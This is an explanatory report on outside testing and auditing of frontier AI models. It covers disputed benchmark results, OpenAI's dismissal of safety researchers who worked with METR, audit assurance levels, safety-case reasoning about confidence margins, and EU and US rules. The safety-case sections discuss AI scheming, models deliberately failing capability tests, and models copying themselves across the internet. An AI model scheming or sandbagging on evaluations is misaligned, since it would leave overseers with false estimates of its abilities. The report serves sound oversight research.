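This dispute was at least partly resolved. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, though it does not explain on its results page what changed. Fable 5 still has no ARC-AGI-3 score, but several other models lack one too, so data retention may not be the reason. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three.

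Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes the refusals as still frequent in September. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, older Claude models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a larger difference than the gap between many leading models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A tester working inside a company relies on employees who know which records exist and can explain them. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

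Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any.

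Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They say she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted by ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published details of the violations, and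 METR declined to comment.

The public record does not show who is right. Both sides could be describing the same events, if Korbak told METR something that he considered part of his job and OpenAI considered confidential. Such a misunderstanding is plausible because, according to the letter, the policies for the investigation were still being developed during the work. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear. Wang's case is weaker evidence of a problem with outside testing, because neither account of the email concerns a tester.

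The dismissals could make other employees more guarded with testers, whatever OpenAI's motive was. The three say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but outsiders can't easily check this. They also fear the company will use their departure to reduce METR's access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on September 12 to give them ongoing access similar to an employee's.

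### Rules for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more formal system before most of these disputes. Auditors would use non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims, and examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

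At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice. The second level requires more internal information and less trust in the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for developers of advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

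On that scale, METR's work on Sol was probably no higher than the first level, because METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Stating the level would help readers, who might otherwise assume that any outside assessment is a full audit.

Auditors could examine model internals, training methods, computing budgets and governance records, and could interview staff. A few auditors might see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system might summarise it for them. Formal interviews would give employees some protection, since talking to the auditor would be part of an agreed procedure. But Korbak says talking to METR was already his job, so a company would also have to specify which information its employees may share.

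The paper's rules on conflicts of interest would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which would have revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from the start. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. People would also have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company.

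ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's public release and does not let sponsors delay them.

A waiting period would cause problems in a field with so few specialists. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside group that studies AI misalignment. Moves like theirs bring testing expertise into companies but also give testers a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer. The paper also calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, which long waiting periods would slow.

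Payment is the least developed part of the proposal. If companies pay their auditors, an auditor who publishes harsh findings risks losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models and for a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, including METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles, but their employers could also gain from more demand for audits.

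### Can a tester have both access and freedom?

A company will not show outsiders its training methods if they can publish whatever they see. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. Testers who refuse such terms can publish freely but measure less. Vals AI was free to publish its scores for Fable 5, but it could not test the model on the questions that the filters blocked. METR could study Anthropic's unpublished data but had to accept redactions in its report.

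Testers also have secrets to protect. ARC Prize requires confidentiality because its benchmark would lose much of its value if companies could keep its private puzzles. That requirement delayed the verified tests as much as Anthropic's retention rule did.

This argument justifies keeping details secret, but not letting a company control the conclusions. Anthropic's redactions left METR's main estimate in place, so readers have to take more on trust but still learn what METR concluded. A contract could let a company remove specific technical details within a fixed time, require the report to mark each removal, and leave the overall judgement to the tester. A dispute could still arise when the conclusion itself reveals a secret, and someone other than the company would need to settle it.

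METR's informal understanding with OpenAI was already close to this arrangement. If OpenAI only wanted to protect confidential information, it would have given up little by putting that limit in the contract.

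## How much weight can a safety case put on a company's own results?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and AI companies have begun to write them. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from the company's own tests of its model. Those tests support only some of the argument's premises, and the support is weak if the model scored close to the level considered dangerous.

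### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence is a test result, an expert's opinion or a record that supports a claim. An argument connects the two, often by replacing a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can. For example, it might replace "the model can't find flaws in real software" with "the model failed a set of hacking challenges", which assumes that the challenges resemble real attacks. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such a step a "defeater".

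An inability argument in a safety case is the claim that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, even without safeguards. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on such arguments at the time. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument about hacking. In their example, the company must show that its model would not enable someone without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure as skillfully as a cybersecurity apprentice.

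| Premise | Main evidence | Does it rest on the company's own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen scenarios include the easiest ways to do serious harm | Earlier research, expert advice | No |
| The test tasks predict success in real attacks | Expert judgement, experiments | Partly |
| The danger line matches an apprentice's skill | Tests of people working without the model | Partly |
| The model scored below the line | Test results | Yes |
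| The testers got close to the model's full ability | Records of prompts, tools and extra training | Yes |
| The model did not fail on purpose | Extra training on the tasks, trends across earlier models | Yes |
| Someone will notice new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring after release | No, though the company does much of the monitoring |

An outside tester could supply the evidence in the three "yes" rows, but the company usually does. The company also tends to choose the tasks, and one defeater Goemans and colleagues list is that testers may prefer tasks the model does badly on. Repeating the tests exactly would not reveal this problem, because an outsider would get the same low score on the same unsuitable tasks.

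### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two main premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
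2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first premise rests on published research and on a comparison with employees, whom ordinary oversight has so far kept from doing severe harm. The second rests on the company's own tests.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case that Gemini is unable to scheme. They conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities needed for scheming when tested on the company's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacked them in real use (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

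The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They declined to give numbers, but an invented example shows what weak support means. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time because the tasks differ from real use. A failure is then 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Someone who was 90% confident that the model lacked it (odds of 9 to 1) would be about 94% confident after seeing it fail (odds of about 17 to 1).

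Some of the reviewers' main objections concern the first premise, which no test of Gemini could settle. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

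The top-level claim in Google DeepMind's safety case was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. That claim did not mention scheming, which weakens a possible reply that the case was about scheming, not accidents. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing its tests, which lets outsiders run them.

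### How small doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how sure a company must be of each step. They took a fragment of the hacking argument with seven parts, all of which have to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the company needs about 99.3% confidence in each part, because, if the doubts are independent,

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

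If a company is 90% sure that its test result reflects the model's real ability, and 99.3% sure of each of the other six parts of its argument, its confidence in the conclusion is about 86%. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

Two separate lines of evidence for the same claim can justify more confidence than one. Google DeepMind's second premise has two, since the argument holds if Gemini lacks either stealth or situational awareness. If each set of tests had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But the same company ran both sets, so they could share a fault, such as weak elicitation. If there is a 5% chance that a shared fault invalidates both, confidence cannot exceed 95% however many tests the company adds. An outside test with a different setup would help more than another internal one.

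Barrett, Fox and colleagues found such probabilities hard to estimate. They tried using language models to simulate a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment, including work by AI companies and AISI, and notes that none of it had gone through formal peer review.

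### Does the record of launch scores carry over?

The average excess of one to five points in companies' launch scores comes from tests on which they wanted to do well. If dangerous-capability scores were inflated too, an inability argument based on them would be cautious, because the real model would be less capable than the company assumed. But companies have the opposite incentive on those tests, so a reader can't assume the scores are cautious or correct them by adding or subtracting five points.

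Test setup affects scores on safety tests as well as launch benchmarks, whatever result the tester hopes for. Companies that get more out of their own models for a launch can use the same skill when they test for dangerous abilities, but readers need evidence that they did. Readers can check this by comparing the two setups. If a company used its best harness and maximum reasoning effort for its launch benchmarks, but a basic harness and a small token budget for its hacking test, a low hacking score is weak evidence that the model can't hack.

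When a company relies on safeguards, it again has the usual launch incentive to want a high score, for example for the share of harmful requests that its filters block. An exaggerated score would make the system look safer than it is. Safeguard arguments will become more common as models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) predicts that AI systems able to automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves across the internet at a profit. A company could not honestly make an inability argument about those abilities.

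### Working out a margin

Suppose a company reports that its model solved 20% of 100 hacking tasks, and a score of 50% would count as dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on this threshold while designing the test, which prevents the company from moving it after seeing the score. The table shows how errors of several sizes would change the 20%.

| Possible error | Corrected score (%) | Still below 50%? |
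|---|---|---|
| The company's score is 5 points too low | 25 | Yes |
| Chance (top of the 95% interval for 100 tasks) | 28 | Yes |
| A larger token budget raises the score by 59%, the largest gain AISI found in its simulated network attacks | 32 | Yes |
| Better memory settings multiply the score by 2.9, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games | 58 | No |

The last row depends on how one applies the ARC-AGI-3 result. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 4. The same change in odds would raise a score of 20% to about 50%, which is right at the threshold. Neither figure is a forecast for hacking, since ARC-AGI-3 rewards memory and efficiency in unfamiliar games. But a leading model's score has changed by that much, so the company would have to explain why the same couldn't happen on this test.

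A safety case can state its margin as the factor by which the score would have to rise:

50 / 20 = 2.5.

The company's claim would then be that the model stays below the 50% danger line unless better elicitation raises its score more than 2.5-fold. Allowing for chance, the true score could be as high as 28%, and a rise of about 1.8-fold (50/28) would reach the line. To allow for both chance and a 2.9-fold rise, the reported score would have to be about 11% or lower, because the 95% interval for 11% reaches 17%, and 2.9 times 17% is just under 50%.

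Margins also have to cover later models, unless the company repeats its tests for each one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes buffers that developers measure in months or in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind expected its scheming case to cover immediate successors within four months. AISI's February 2026 estimate was that hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, which would mean growth by a factor of

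2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8

over that period. AISI's estimate concerns the length of tasks that models can complete, so it doesn't translate directly into a test score, but it does suggest that even a four-month buffer has to be substantial.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound on ability. That is a sensible default, although contamination or cheating can push a score above the model's real ability. Better evidence could justify a smaller margin:

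- Scores stop rising as testers add computation. AISI saw no such levelling off in its network attacks, so those results would not justify a smaller margin.
- Testers improve the prompts, tools and extra training over several rounds until the gains run out, and independent reviewers read the records.
- An outside tester with a different harness gets a similar score.
- The company shows how far scores for its earlier models rose after release, when users had found better ways to run them.

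### Three positions on companies' own tests

Some companies rely on their own results as the best available evidence, as Google DeepMind did in its safety case on scheming. The best argument for doing so is that companies know their models and can get the most out of them. They can remove safeguards, read a model's raw reasoning, train the model further on the test tasks and run it at cost. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous ability, Epoch AI's score for o3-mini, about a third of OpenAI's, would have been falsely reassuring. But companies that can obtain the highest scores may not try as hard when a high score would delay a release.

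Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework" and want outsiders to verify the results before anyone relies on them. They argue that public reports seldom give enough detail to show how a company ran a test or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. California's expert report on AI policy made a similar argument, citing the tobacco industry as an example of companies that misled the public despite the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would hold researchers to such standards when they present safety claims at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

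Outside verification is only as good as the test, so a useful check has to cover the choice of tasks and how the model's capabilities were elicited. A check can be useful without a re-run, as METR's review of Anthropic's private risk report showed.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues go further, arguing that tests of a model's behaviour can't justify a high-stakes release on their own. The tests show what the model did on particular tasks, while the safety claim is that it lacks an ability. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) defends a similar view. The reviewers point out that the aviation, car and nuclear industries also examine how a company manages risk. They want developers to keep updating a safety case with data on odd behaviour and near misses. Brundage and colleagues would likewise withdraw an audit's findings when the assumptions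 behind them stop being true.

The strongest reason to demand monitoring is that real use can reveal abilities no tester thought to look for. But monitoring finds a dangerous ability only after people can use it. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could happen faster than a company can respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Companies also hold most of the monitoring data, so outsiders would have to check that data too.

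The margin between a model's score and the danger line is a reasonable guide to how much verification a safety case needs. If the model scores 1% and the danger line is 50%, a careful test by the company may be enough, since a different setup would have to raise the score fifty-fold to reach the line. If the model scores 20%, an outsider should run the test with its own setup. Monitoring should continue in both cases, but it can't make up for a thin margin if the harm would be irreversible.

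### What the rules require

None of the main rules in the EU, California and New York requires anyone to repeat a company's tests.

| Rule | Applies from | Outside testing | Replication of the company's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2025, for companies that sign | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| European Commission's powers under the AI Act | August 2, 2026 | The Commission may test models itself or appoint experts | Possible, not required |
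| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Not required | Not required, disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Not required | Not required, disclosure only |

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must get adequate access and time, and under the chapter at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. They run their own evaluations and don't have to repeat the company's.

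A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip the evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This requires the new model to score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The signatory can run those benchmarks itself, so an understated score for the new model could help it avoid the outside evaluation that would expose the error.

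The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Companies must explain the margin in a report to the Commission's AI Office, along with all the relevant results, the elicitation methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples could reveal basic faults, such as answers cut short, without re-running the test. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight companies' reported methods with the code's standard. It looked for measures such as varying the computation, tools and prompts, but comparing published reports can't confirm how well a company applied them.

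The Commission can now check companies' results itself. Since August 2, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph explains that the Commission may test a model if the company's documents are insufficient or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk.

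*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include source code, model weights and everything the company's own employees can reach. The European Commission can also make the company switch off logging of its tests, which would help keep its questions secret. With such access, it could repeat a company's test or run a harder one.

Staffing may limit how often it does so. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small and says qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contract that person has had with an AI provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may count against testers who already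 know the models well.

American state laws require less. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the last item as the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", so a company can comply by reporting that there were none. Companies can also redact parts of what they publish.

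Lawmakers in both states considered stronger duties. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols, which is different from repeating their tests.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, lawmakers removed the original bill's requirement for yearly reports from outside auditors. The state's Department of Financial Services may still consider additional reporting requirements.
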